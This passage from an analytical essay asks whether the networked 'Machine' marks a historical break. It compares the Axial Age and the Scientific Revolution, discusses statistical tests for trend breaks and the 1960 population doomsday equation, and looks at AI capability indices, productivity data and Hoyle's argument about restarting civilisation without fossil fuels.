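- Rulers and commoners are equals.

The other five concern institutions: a formal legal code, laws that apply to everyone, limits on the ruler's power, full-time officials, and a way to remove a ruler.

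Research assistants searched the published scholarship on each society, recorded every trait as present, absent or unknown, and wrote a note justifying each choice. Historians and archaeologists then checked the entries, and where they disagreed, the database kept both answers. The team looked at ordinary people's beliefs as well as official ones. For Greece in 300 BCE, they considered popular worship as well as the philosophical schools of Athens. They then counted how many traits each region had in each century.

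If Jaspers was right, the count should be low everywhere before 800 BCE and then climb steeply in his five regions. Mullins and colleagues instead found important traits hundreds of years before the Axial Age, and in some cases thousands. These are some of the regions that fit badly:

| Region | Before 800 BCE | During or after the Axial Age |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Moral rules, gods who judged the dead, written law, full-time officials | Rulers were still gods |
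| Turkey | Hittite moral rules backed by the gods | Persian rule makes later changes hard to attribute |
| Israel-Palestine | Ten of the twelve traits | Limits on rulers remained weak |
| Greece | Rulers who did not claim to be divine | Popular gods cared little how people treated one another |
| China | Moral duties, laws and officials under the Shang kings | The idea of a divine ruler first appeared in the third century BCE |
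| Italy | Too little evidence | Emperors faced fewer limits than the leaders of the Republic had |
| Japan | Too little evidence | Rulers remained divine long after Buddhism arrived |

Egypt is the clearest of these cases. In the Book of the Dead, which Egyptians placed in tombs from about 1500 BCE, a dead man tells a court of gods that he has not killed, stolen or cheated with the scales, and the gods weigh his heart to see whether he is telling the truth. Egypt therefore had a moral religion with punishment after death at least seven centuries before the Axial Age began.

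Some of the other early evidence is weaker. Mullins and colleagues concede that it is hard to imagine any society working without moral rules, so finding such rules early is no surprise. The high early score for Israel-Palestine partly reflects the beliefs of the Egyptians who ruled the area in the second millennium BCE, so Egypt is to some extent counted twice. India fits Jaspers's account best, but so little evidence survives from before the Buddha that nobody can be sure how much of his moral teaching was new.

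The study also supports part of the thesis. New philosophies and religions did appear in Jaspers's five regions at about the time he gave, and they made stronger claims about human equality than most earlier creeds, though they seldom extended those claims to women. But the study rules out the claim that a package of changes first arrived together in those places at that time.

### A stage, not an age

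The Seshat researchers later widened the survey to 13 regions, adding West Africa, Hawaii, the Mississippi valley and the Andes. In *Was There Ever an Axial Age?*, the conclusion to *Seshat History of the Axial Age* (2019), Whitehouse, François and colleagues answer "sort of". They think there was no axial age, but there is an axial stage that societies reach at different dates.

In their account, people in small groups keep bullies and cheats in check through gossip, shame and family ties. As societies grow, these methods stop working and rulers turn to force. The database shows human sacrifice in fewer than 10% of small-scale societies but over 80% of middle-sized ones, such as early kingdoms. Terror works until a state becomes so large and varied that factions are strong enough to rebel. Rulers who want their states to survive then have to accept moral limits, and belief in gods who watch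 over rich and poor alike helps enforce them. The researchers put the turning point at about a million people.

Their own survey contains exceptions. The Inca empire was far larger than that but had few of the traits. In Cambodia, kingship became more absolute even as Buddhism spread. The twelve traits were also most common in the 2,000 years after the Axial Age, which suggests that they accumulated slowly, with many reversals.

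The figure of a million people has another problem. It came from *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, a 2019 paper in *Nature* by many of the same researchers, who reported that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing usually appeared after a society had passed that size. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and Bulbulia, 2021) pointed out that 61% of the entries on such gods were unknown, mostly for smaller societies, and that the original team had counted them as absent. When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown entries, belief in these gods came first.

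Coding missing evidence as absence can create a false threshold. Suppose half of the societies of every size believed in a god who punished thieves. Historians find the belief in half of the large societies, which had scribes, but can't tell what the small ones believed because they had no writing. If researchers enter "absent" for every small society, moral gods will seem to appear when societies grow large, even though the only change was that people began to write.

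One of the original researchers replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* that the critics had themselves overlooked that large states often imposed their gods on smaller neighbours. A small kingdom converted by an empire will seem to have had moral gods before it grew, even though the belief came from a society that was already large. The point is fair, and the researcher claimed that the original result returns once the analysis allows for it. But the researchers' reanalysis also weakened their conclusions, and they withdrew the original paper in July 2021, as Retraction Watch reported. A revised version appeared in a specialist journal in June 2022, according to a note on Keio University's *Big data reveals coevolution of religion and society over 10,000 years* (2019).

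The retraction removes much of the support for a threshold at a million people. It does less to weaken the finding that there was no single Axial Age. Mullins and colleagues found that the traits appeared too early to fit Jaspers's account, whereas counting gaps in the record as absences makes traits seem to appear later than they did.

### Thinking about thinking

Defenders of the Axial Age can reply that these researchers counted the wrong things. The American sociologist Robert Bellah argued in *Religion in Human Evolution* (2011) that the novelty was "second-order thinking", or thinking about thinking. People had always had rules, gods and stories, but he believed that in the Axial Age some began to ask what makes a rule just or a story true, which let them criticise a whole social order, not just a bad king.

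Mathematics shows the difference. A Babylonian clay tablet from between about 1800 and 1600 BCE gives the square root of two to within one part in two million. More than a thousand years later, Greek mathematicians proved that no fraction equals it exactly. The Babylonians had an excellent method of calculation, but the Greeks had asked a different kind of question, about what calculation could and could not achieve. A researcher who recorded only whether each society had mathematics would miss this difference.

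Mullins and colleagues accept that they could not measure ways of thinking directly and had to look for their effects on law, religion and government. Their study therefore does not refute Bellah's claim, but that is partly because the claim is so hard to test. Nearly all the evidence for how ancient people thought comes from writing, so a culture without writing could have had sceptics whose doubts left no trace.

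*A quantitative philology of introspection* describes an attempt to measure the change in surviving texts, using a computer to estimate how close each text's language was in meaning to the word "introspection". In the Bible, the closeness increased from the older books to the later ones. In Greek and Roman literature, it rose and fell roughly as those societies did. This is mixed support at best, because a lasting change in how people think should not have faded when a society declined, and the study covered neither India nor China.

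### Why then

*Increased Affluence Explains the Emergence of Ascetic Wisdoms and Moralizing Religions* (2015), by Nicolas Baumard and colleagues, attributes the timing of the Axial Age to wealth. They measured wealth using estimates of the energy each person captured per day in food, animal feed, fuel and materials. In their model, religions that preach self-discipline become likely once a society passes about 20,000 kilocalories per person per day, roughly ten times what a person eats. They think Greece, northern India and China all reached that level shortly before the new teachings appeared, and that earlier states such as Egypt had not.

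Their explanation is psychological. Poor and insecure people benefit from taking what they can while it is available, whereas people who expect to be comfortable next year can be patient and cooperate. *Material security, life history, and moralistic religions* tested this idea on 592 people in eight present-day societies and found no reliable link between how secure they were and how much they thought their gods cared about morality. This is only indirect evidence against the explanation, since a whole society may change in ways that comparing its members doesn't reveal. A more serious problem is that the model relies on very few breakthroughs and on rough estimates of ancient energy use. Baumard's team described their own measures as very crude. The Egyptian belief in a judgement of the dead also appeared earlier than the model predicts.

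Still, the theory shows how gradual growth could produce something new in kind. If it is right, the change happens in a society whenever it becomes rich enough, and the date 500 BCE is not significant in itself.

In *Reconceptualizing the Axial Age as the re-emergence of transcendence*, the sociologist Abrutyn still treats the Axial Age as a break but disagrees with many scholars about what changed. He argues that people in societies without writing also reach for something beyond themselves when they gather for ritual, so the Axial Age was not, as those scholars say, when people first conceived of a sacred world beyond the everyday one. In his account, kings and their priests later took control of access to the sacred. In Mesopotamia, the priests depended on the palace for their training and living, and much of what went on in the temples was closed to the public.

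In the first millennium BCE, iron weapons and tools helped empires and cities grow, and trade created a middle class that could support teachers of its own. Prophets, monks and scholars used that support to build religious organisations independent of the king. Abrutyn thinks this independence was the new development. Its extent varied by place, and in China Confucians remained closely tied to the state.

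Two ancient cases illustrate how much independence could matter. In the fourteenth century BCE, the pharaoh Akhenaten closed temples and ordered Egypt to worship a single god, the sun disc. His successors restored the old gods within a few years of his death. In 586 BCE, Babylon destroyed the temple in Jerusalem and ended the kingdom of Judah, but Judeans in exile kept their religion because it had come to depend on texts and habits that a family could take anywhere. Akhenaten had several of the axial traits about eight hundred years before the exile, but he lacked an organisation that could outlive him.

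Abrutyn's version therefore explains a result in the Seshat data that seems to rule out an Axial Age. Traits can appear early and repeatedly without lasting, so a search for first appearances will miss the change that made them permanent, if there was one. But his version also makes the Axial Age harder to date, because independence came gradually.

The Egyptologist Jan Assmann argued that the decisive change came later still, when communities fixed their sacred and classic texts, between about 200 BCE and 200 CE, just after Jaspers's age ends. Teachers whose followers did not preserve their words have been forgotten, however original they were. The Axial Age may seem to have had so many great thinkers partly because later people chose to copy its books.

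### The Scientific Revolution

The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield did much to shape the modern reputation of the Scientific Revolution with *The Origins of Modern Science*, published in 1949, the same year as Jaspers's book. He wrote that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything since the rise of Christianity" and that the Renaissance and the Reformation were mere episodes within medieval Christendom by comparison.

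Steven Shapin opened *The Scientific Revolution* (1996) by declaring that there was no such thing. He meant that the seventeenth century had no single body of knowledge called science that could undergo a revolution, and no single method that its supposed leaders shared. Robert Boyle based his claims about air on experiments before witnesses, while Thomas Hobbes thought experiments could never give the certainty of geometry. Isaac Newton wrote at great length on alchemy and biblical prophecy. Most Europeans never heard of any of this work. Shapin accepted that many participants believed they were doing something radically new, but he thought historians had combined various local changes into one event.

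In *The Invention of Science* (2015), David Wootton defends the view that the Scientific Revolution was a real break. He dates it from 1572, when the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe observed a new star in a sky thought to be unchanging, to 1704, when Newton published his *Opticks*. Wootton compares an educated Englishman in 1600 with one in the 1730s. The first believed in witches, and that a murdered body would bleed if the murderer came near. The second had looked through a telescope and a microscope, and knew no educated person who still believed in witches. People also began to use "fact", "evidence" and "hypothesis" in something like their modern senses, and Wootton argues that they needed the words because they were doing something new.

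Venus is one of his best cases. In Ptolemy's ancient system, Venus always stays between the earth and the sun, so an observer on earth should never see it fully lit. In 1610 Galileo used a telescope to observe that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the moon. That can happen only if Venus goes round the sun. Competent astronomers could not defend Ptolemy's arrangement for long after that, and nobody has revived it.

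The observation of Venus's phases brought an irreversible change that can be dated, but the change was smaller than a revolution in knowledge, or even in astronomy. It ruled out Ptolemy's system without proving Copernicus right, because Tycho's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, predicted the same phases.

Other sciences changed at other times. Butterfield himself gave a chapter to the "postponed" revolution in chemistry, which came with Antoine Lavoisier in the late eighteenth century. The revolution in biology came later, with Darwin, and doctors were still bleeding patients in the nineteenth century. Shapin seems right that these changes were not a single event, but Wootton also seems right that something new in kind had appeared in astronomy and physics by 1700, and that scientists in other fields later learned from it.

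Ali Almelhem and colleagues looked for the change in a much larger body of writing, 173,031 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. For *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress in the Run-up to the Industrial Revolution* (2023), they used a computer to sort these works by the subjects their vocabulary suggested. They found that the language of science began to separate from the language of religion in the seventeenth century, when Butterfield and Wootton would expect the change. The separation also looks gradual, as Shapin would expect. The study does not rely on a list of great discoveries chosen with hindsight, but it covers only one country, and writers may change their vocabulary before or after they change their minds.

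### Whether either has a date like 1995

The Netscape flotation that Kelly's essay commemorates took place on 9 August 1995. The company offered its shares at $28 and they closed at $58.25, although it was 16 months old and had yet to make a profit. The date is precise, but it is an odd one for the birth of a planetary computing system. Tim Berners-Lee had proposed the web in 1989, fewer than one person in a hundred was online when the shares went on sale, and Netscape's browser was gone by 2008.

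In the older cases, the nearest equivalents to the Netscape flotation are the moments when a movement won powerful backers. The emperor Ashoka gave Buddhism his support in the third century BCE, more than a century after the Buddha's death by most estimates. Charles II granted the Royal Society its charter in 1662, more than a century after Copernicus published his theory. Events like these help explain why an idea spread. Historians don't treat either as the start of the Axial Age or the Scientific Revolution, and there is no better reason to treat the Netscape flotation as the start of the Machine.

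Kelly could give up the date and keep most of the comparison. The Axial Age lasted six centuries on Jaspers's dates, and the Scientific Revolution lasted well over a century on Wootton's. Both produced ways of thinking, and organisations to teach them, that outlived the states where they began. A planetary network could be a change of that sort without starting on a particular date. But it would then have to prove as lasting, and no one can yet know whether it will.

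It would also be at an early stage. American researchers first linked two distant computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in 1969, 57 years ago. In 1600, 57 years after Copernicus published his theory, no astronomer had used a telescope, and the historian Robert Westman could find only ten people who had by then accepted that the earth really goes round the sun.

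## Whether the figures show a break now

Statisticians can already test last year's figures for a break in level or rate, although historians may need centuries to judge what has lasted.

### How to test for a break

Statisticians usually start by plotting the figures on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Growth at a constant percentage rate makes a straight line, and a change in the rate makes a bend. They then fit one line to the whole series and separate lines to the periods before and after the suspected break, and compare the errors of the two fits.

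Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they can lie along the same path. They are evidence of a break only if they improve the fit by more than chance usually would. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for this in 1960, but it works properly only if the researcher chooses the date beforehand. Someone who tries every possible date and reports the best one is more likely to find a bend that arose by chance. Later statisticians found that the test score then has to be about twice as high to count as evidence.

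Another safeguard is to test each curve's predictions against figures it was not fitted to. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares eight curves this way. They range from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

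All these methods take time to detect a change. If growth rises from 1% to 3% a year, the quantity is only 6% above its old path after three years. If the yearly figures can be wrong by 5% either way, nobody could be confident of the change much sooner than that.

### Why an exponential has no special year

The point where an exponential curve seems to turn upwards depends on where the chart ends. People tend to notice this point on charts of computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called it the "knee of the curve" and wrote that technology was beginning to reach it.

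Take something that doubles every two years. In twenty years it grows 1,024-fold, and halfway through it has reached only a thirty-second of its final height. A chart from 1980 to 2000 therefore looks almost flat for a decade and then shoots up. A chart from 2000 to 2020 has numbers a thousand times larger on its vertical axis but exactly the same shape, and the year 2000, which was the dizzying peak of the first chart, is now part of the flat stretch. In symbols, with growth rate *g* and a shift of *s* years,

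e^(g(t + s)) = e^(gs) × e^(gt)

Moving along the curve only multiplies every value by a constant, and a new scale on the axis cancels that out.

Kelly made this argument himself in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website, The Technium, less than a year after he announced the birth of the Machine. He discussed one of Kurzweil's charts of great events, which stopped about 30 years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line, it put the singularity at the present day. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin would have reached the same conclusion about his own time if he had drawn the chart in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but the point survives him.)

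Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that he meant something like the event horizon around a black hole, a boundary that outsiders can hardly see past, rather than a point of infinity. This doesn't help much to identify a break if growth is exponential, because the horizon stays the same distance ahead. Suppose technology improves a thousandfold every twenty years, and no one can picture a change that large. The horizon was then at 2026 for people in 2006, and is at 2046 for people in 2026.

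Kelly's argument also weakens his own earlier essay, which relied heavily on the web's size and how fast it was doubling. But a date can still be special if a fast-growing quantity overtakes a slower one then, as industry overtook farming in Hanson's model. The date of the crossing is the same however the chart is drawn. A date can also be special if the growth rate changes then, because the resulting bend on a logarithmic scale doesn't move when the chart is extended.

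### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Some curves that look exponential do have a special date. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* with an equation in which world population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), he did not believe in the infinity and used the equation to get attention. The *Science* article ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold the average family to little more than two children.

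Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they get larger, because their members compete for food and space. But von Foerster and his co-authors based their equation on the argument that humans can communicate and so form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole species would behave like one player in a game against nature, and more people would mean better technology and faster growth. That single player is much like the Machine Kelly described 45 years later.

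They fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where N is the population and T is the number of years left before 2026.87. The typical error was about 7%. Because the power is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever half the remaining time has passed. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, and the one after that 8. An infinite number of doublings fits into the 67 years.

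This growth is hyperbolic. Unlike an exponential curve, a hyperbolic one becomes infinite at a fixed date, which can be calculated from any part of the curve. The three calculated that Napoleon, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years.

For the year 2000, T is 26.87. Raised to the power 0.99 that is 26.0, and 179 billion divided by 26.0 is 6.9 billion. The table compares the formula with the United Nations' estimates of actual population:

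| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years, population ran ahead of the forecast. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the predicted doomsday. By current estimates, it fell below the forecast around that time.

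But the trend had broken much earlier. According to the formula, population growth should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, was below the formula's rate by 1980, and is now under 1%. When Umpleby wrote his note, growth had peaked about twenty years earlier, but the forecast would still have seemed to be doing well to anyone who looked only at total population.

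*End of the world in 2026?* compares the model with the real figures and suggests that it failed because it ignored finite resources. That is a reasonable criticism of the equation, but growth slowed because women had fewer children, not because of shortage. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have fewer than two and a half now, because more children survived, more girls went to school and contraception spread. Food supply per person rose over the same decades.

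Scott Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) describes the model as a loop in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. He argues that the loop broke when prosperity stopped leading to larger families. He thinks AI might restart it by letting people turn money into researchers, but this is speculation about technology and wouldn't make a failed forecast about births correct.

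The world had about 8.3 billion people on the predicted doomsday, if we add together ITU's estimates of people online and offline in IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). The original article allowed an error of five and a half years in its date, but even if doomsday were in 2032, the formula would still put the population at about 33 billion now. The premise about communication doesn't fit the figures either, because more people can communicate with one another than ever before, yet population is growing more slowly than at any time since at least 1950.

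### The growth of the system

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated how much information all the world's devices could handle between 1986 and 2007. Their growth rates imply these doubling times and total increases:

| Capacity | Growth per year | Time to double | Increase over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 years | about 15,000 times |
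| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years | about 180 times |
| Storage | 23% | 3.3 years | about 77 times |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 12 years | about 3.4 times |

By 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second, according to The Kurzweil Library's summary (2011) of the study. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2011), Hilbert and López called this roughly comparable to the greatest number of nerve impulses one human brain can produce in a second, about 10¹⁷. If computing capacity grew at 58% a year throughout, it passed 10¹⁷ around 1998. Kelly's comparison of web links with synapses implied that the network overtook a brain some twenty years later. Because two reasonable ways of counting give such different dates, neither date is a good candidate for the birth of a mind.

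An average over 21 years also can't show whether growth changed partway through. The study's best evidence of a turning point is the shift to digital storage. Digital formats came to hold most of the world's stored information in the early 2000s, and by 2007 their share was 94%. The date when they passed half is close to the one Kelly chose, and it doesn't depend on how a chart is scaled.

More recent figures for computing cover only parts of the total, and those parts have grown at different rates. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reported that the speed of the fastest supercomputer grew by 82% a year from 2007 to 2016. At that rate, a supercomputer would have reached a billion billion operations a second by 2020. The first to pass that mark in the official rankings was Frontier, in 2022, which implies growth of only about 50% a year. Computing power from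 AI chips has grown faster. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. But Nvidia's share of the world's computing also rose in those years, so the total must have grown more slowly.

Whether growth in internet use appears to be speeding up depends on how it is measured. Internet users made up 15% of humanity in 2005, then passed 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019, according to ABC Color. Their share rose by 2.5 percentage points a year from 2005 to 2019 and has risen by 3.7 points a year since, which looks like acceleration. But the annual growth rate in the number of users fell from about 14% before 2009 to 8.5% over the next decade and 7% since. The latest annual rates are lower still, at 2.9% and then 3.3% in ITU (2025).

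Neither pattern is much evidence for or against a break, because the share of people online can't go above 100%. If everyone alive came online tomorrow, the number of users would rise by less than a third. We would expect growth to slow when almost everyone is already connected, whether or not the network has changed history.

### The capability of AI systems

The clearest recent bend is in what AI models can do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 sets of test questions. No AI model has taken all the tests, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI model together. A high score on a hard test counts for more.

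The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports this as a 90% acceleration. For comparison, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. A later Epoch AI estimate, with scores up to September 2026, puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress on the index seems to have sped up once and then held its new pace, which is a break in rate but no sign of a curve heading for infinity.

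Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves supports the finding on three of four measures. The best fit for those three was one line for older models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because they can check answers automatically.

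The date of the bend is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI found that a series kept by METR, a group that measures how long a task an AI system can complete, accelerated by 40% in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster trend in February or March of that year. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, so it can't have caused the change if the earlier date is right. There may be no exact date. Epoch AI's method allowed for a single break, and its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual.

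A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 140 on the index is as large as the step from 120 to 130. Stretching the upper half of the scale would make progress seem to accelerate more, and squeezing it could make the acceleration disappear. METR's measure is better in this respect because it counts minutes and hours of human work. But both measures rely on tests that people chose with current AI models in mind, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

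Even a certain break in the abilities of separate AI models would not show that a planetary network had begun to think.

### Output per hour

If the network has changed the economy's rate of growth, the change should eventually appear in productivity, or output per hour of work. The longest good series is for the United States, where productivity outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Gordon credits the faster growth to computers and the web. Growth then slowed again, to 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

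Productivity growth returned to its old rate after the surge, so what had looked like a change in the rate only raised the level. Nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.5% left American workers producing about 14% more per hour than they otherwise would have. That gain is valuable, but much smaller than one would expect from an event that ranks with the Scientific Revolution.

Productivity growth has since picked up again. It averaged 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The headline's 3.6% is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate; productivity rose 2.1% over the previous twelve months. Parkiet's Polish report *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised growth figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025.

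The rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% has so far made output per hour less than 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. It also only returns growth to about its average since 1947, which the Bureau puts at 2.1%. The Bureau has just revised its growth figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change as large as the whole rise. One quarter has little effect on an average over nearly seven years, but with revisions this large, a few good quarters can't establish a break.

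### Nordhaus's six tests

A change might already be visible elsewhere before it appears in productivity. Nordhaus worked out what else should be happening if computers were about to push economic growth above 20% a year, his definition of an economic singularity.

In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on how easily firms can replace other inputs with computing. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper compared with labour. If firms respond by using much more than 10% extra computing for each hour of work, they spend a growing share of their budgets on it despite the lower price. Eventually almost the whole economy consists of information technology producing more information technology, and growth accelerates without limit. If firms respond less strongly, computing becomes nearly free but makes little difference, because the economy still needs carpenters, nurses and food.

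In one simulation, he kept the number of workers constant, made capital 10% more productive each year and assumed that firms could substitute it for labour fairly easily. Growth went off the chart after about 70 years. He then looked for the symptoms in American data up to about 2015:

| Symptom of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|
| Firms can easily substitute capital for labour | Unclear |
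| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, but about a century from the critical level |
| Capital is growing ever faster compared with output | No |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Yes, but more than a century away |
| Unmeasured gains in computing are speeding up other industries | No |

Nordhaus (2021) published the final version of the study under the same title. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary written for a discussion forum, reports that the study's tests again put a singularity no earlier than 2100.

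The productivity test still fails, since 2.2% is far below 20%. For the test of capital's share, Nordhaus counted all income that doesn't go to workers and projected that it would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his model, in about 2100. In the third quarter of 2026, workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0% of what they produced, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47% as capital's share. At the rate Nordhaus assumed, 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in 2096, so eleven years of new data have hardly changed his projected date.

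Computers may not be the reason for the trend. Capital's share can also rise because large companies face less competition or because unions have grown weaker, and Nordhaus admitted that economists didn't understand the cause well.

All these projections assume that slow trends will stay slow, which is a weakness because a singularity is by definition a departure from trend. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth looks unremarkable for decades before it explodes. His tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way in 2015, but weaker evidence about 2040.

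### Where the series disagree

Since 2024 the capabilities index has kept up its faster pace, while productivity growth has fallen from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% over the latest year. Productivity growth began to pick up in 2019 or soon after, so much of the increase came before the index sped up and must have had another cause.

Slow adoption could explain the gap. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* describes American firms' use of AI as limited but rising, especially among large ones, with early signs of benefits. A better model doesn't raise anyone's output until they use it for work that matters, and that can take a long time. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

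Faster growth in a small sector also takes time to show up in the total. If a sector makes up 2% of the economy and its growth jumps from 10% to 40% a year, total growth rises by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for a good year. If the sector kept up that pace while everything else grew at 2%, it would be about a sixth of the economy after seven years and would add more than six points to growth. This assumes that its prices hold up. If they fall as fast as its output rises, its share of spending stays the same.

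Nordhaus tested this with American spending on 89 types of goods and services since 1929. People generally spent a slightly smaller share of their money on the things whose prices fell fastest, which held back growth in total consumption by about 0.1% a year. The share going to telephones, computers, internet services and similar goods rose as they got cheaper, but the pattern was too inconsistent for him to conclude that demand for them differs from demand for other things.

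Bad measurement is a less convincing explanation. Official figures miss much of the value of free services, but if better computing helps a firm make furniture or move freight, the gain should appear as more furniture or freight for the same effort, even if the computing itself is mismeasured. Nordhaus looked for such gains outside the technology industries in data up to 2014 and found no broad acceleration.

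The most recent claim of a break concerns the speed of AI research. Globaia, a group that makes visualisations of the planet, reports that METR assessed the AI company Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that the company's pace of progress had about doubled. METR reportedly added that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. A change inside one company could eventually affect everyone, but for now it is less directly connected to the output of the whole economy than the capabilities index is.

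Anyone who expects a large effect can always say that it hasn't arrived yet, so delay needs a deadline as an explanation. Productivity in American factories surged in the 1920s, beginning forty years after Edison's light bulb. If the web followed the same timetable, starting with the Netscape flotation in 1995, its surge would begin around 2035. If productivity is still growing at about 2% a year in the 2040s, delay will no longer be a good explanation, and the surge of 1995 to 2004 will probably have been the network's main effect on output.

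## Whether it could happen only once

Growth can speed up many times, so even a clear break in the figures would not show that its cause was a one-time event. Kelly's claim needs a reason why a planet couldn't build such a system twice, why nobody could undo it, or why nothing later could match it. In 1964, five years before the first two computers joined the ARPANET, an astronomer gave a reason why it couldn't happen twice.

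### Hoyle's one chance

Fred Hoyle was lecturing at the University of Washington that year. In *Of Men and Galaxies*, he responded to the common claim that if humans failed, some other species would take over. He argued that coal, oil and high-grade ores would be gone, and that no species could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology without them. "This is a one-shot affair," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*. He thought the same was true of every other planetary system.

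Hoyle's argument gives a reason why a planetary computing system might emerge only once. It works only if a civilisation uses up nearly all its resources before it falls and its successors can't find substitutes.

Coal has lasted better than he expected. The US Energy Information Administration estimates that the US has about 470 billion short tons of coal, a little under a third of it close enough to the surface for opencast mining. The coal near the surface is about sixty times what Britain mined between 1700 and 1850. According to *Should we buy coal mines?*, one opencast mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produces 66 million tons a year, roughly as much as all of Britain produced in 1850.

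A collapse several centuries from now would leave less coal. One reader of that post guesses that the world burns about 1% of its reserves a year and will eventually leave 5% of mineable coal in the ground. World reserves are about a trillion tonnes, so 5% would still be 25 times what Britain used, but it would probably be the hardest coal to reach. The philosopher William MacAskill once proposed buying a mine to keep some coal for survivors. The post estimates that a 20-year lease on the North Antelope Rochelle mine would cost over $6 billion, including clean-up and lost royalties.

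Hoyle's argument is weaker for metals, because using a metal doesn't destroy it. The world makes about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, some 800 times the iron Britain made in 1850. A blacksmith with charcoal could reshape an old rail without melting it. Thin steel would rust within decades, but rust is iron oxide, as are the main iron ores. Copper would last longer. The ore miners now dig is typically less than 1% copper, while the wire in electric cables is almost pure copper, so a ruined city would be a richer source of copper than a mine.

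### Rebuilding without coal

Heat would be harder to replace than metal. Making metal, glass, concrete and fertiliser takes high temperatures. Lewis Dartnell, a British astrobiologist, has asked whether a society could industrialise without fossil fuels. His answer, reported in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He suggests burning wood for heat and using renewable sources for electricity. Brazil already smelts iron with charcoal from eucalyptus plantations, an example from Dartnell's essay that Lall (2015) highlights in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels*.

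He adds that this would work only for a small population. The historian Tony Wrigley's rule of thumb is that an acre of English woodland yields about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. Replacing the coal Britain mined in 1850 would therefore have taken about 60 million acres of woodland, slightly more than the area of Great Britain.

Survivors would also have to learn how to build efficient engines. In a passage that a blog reposted as *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell asks whether anyone without easy coal would get to test wasteful early steam engines. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned less than 1% of its heat into useful work and was economical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. People with a good engineering library could skip that stage, so a great deal depends on whether such books survive.

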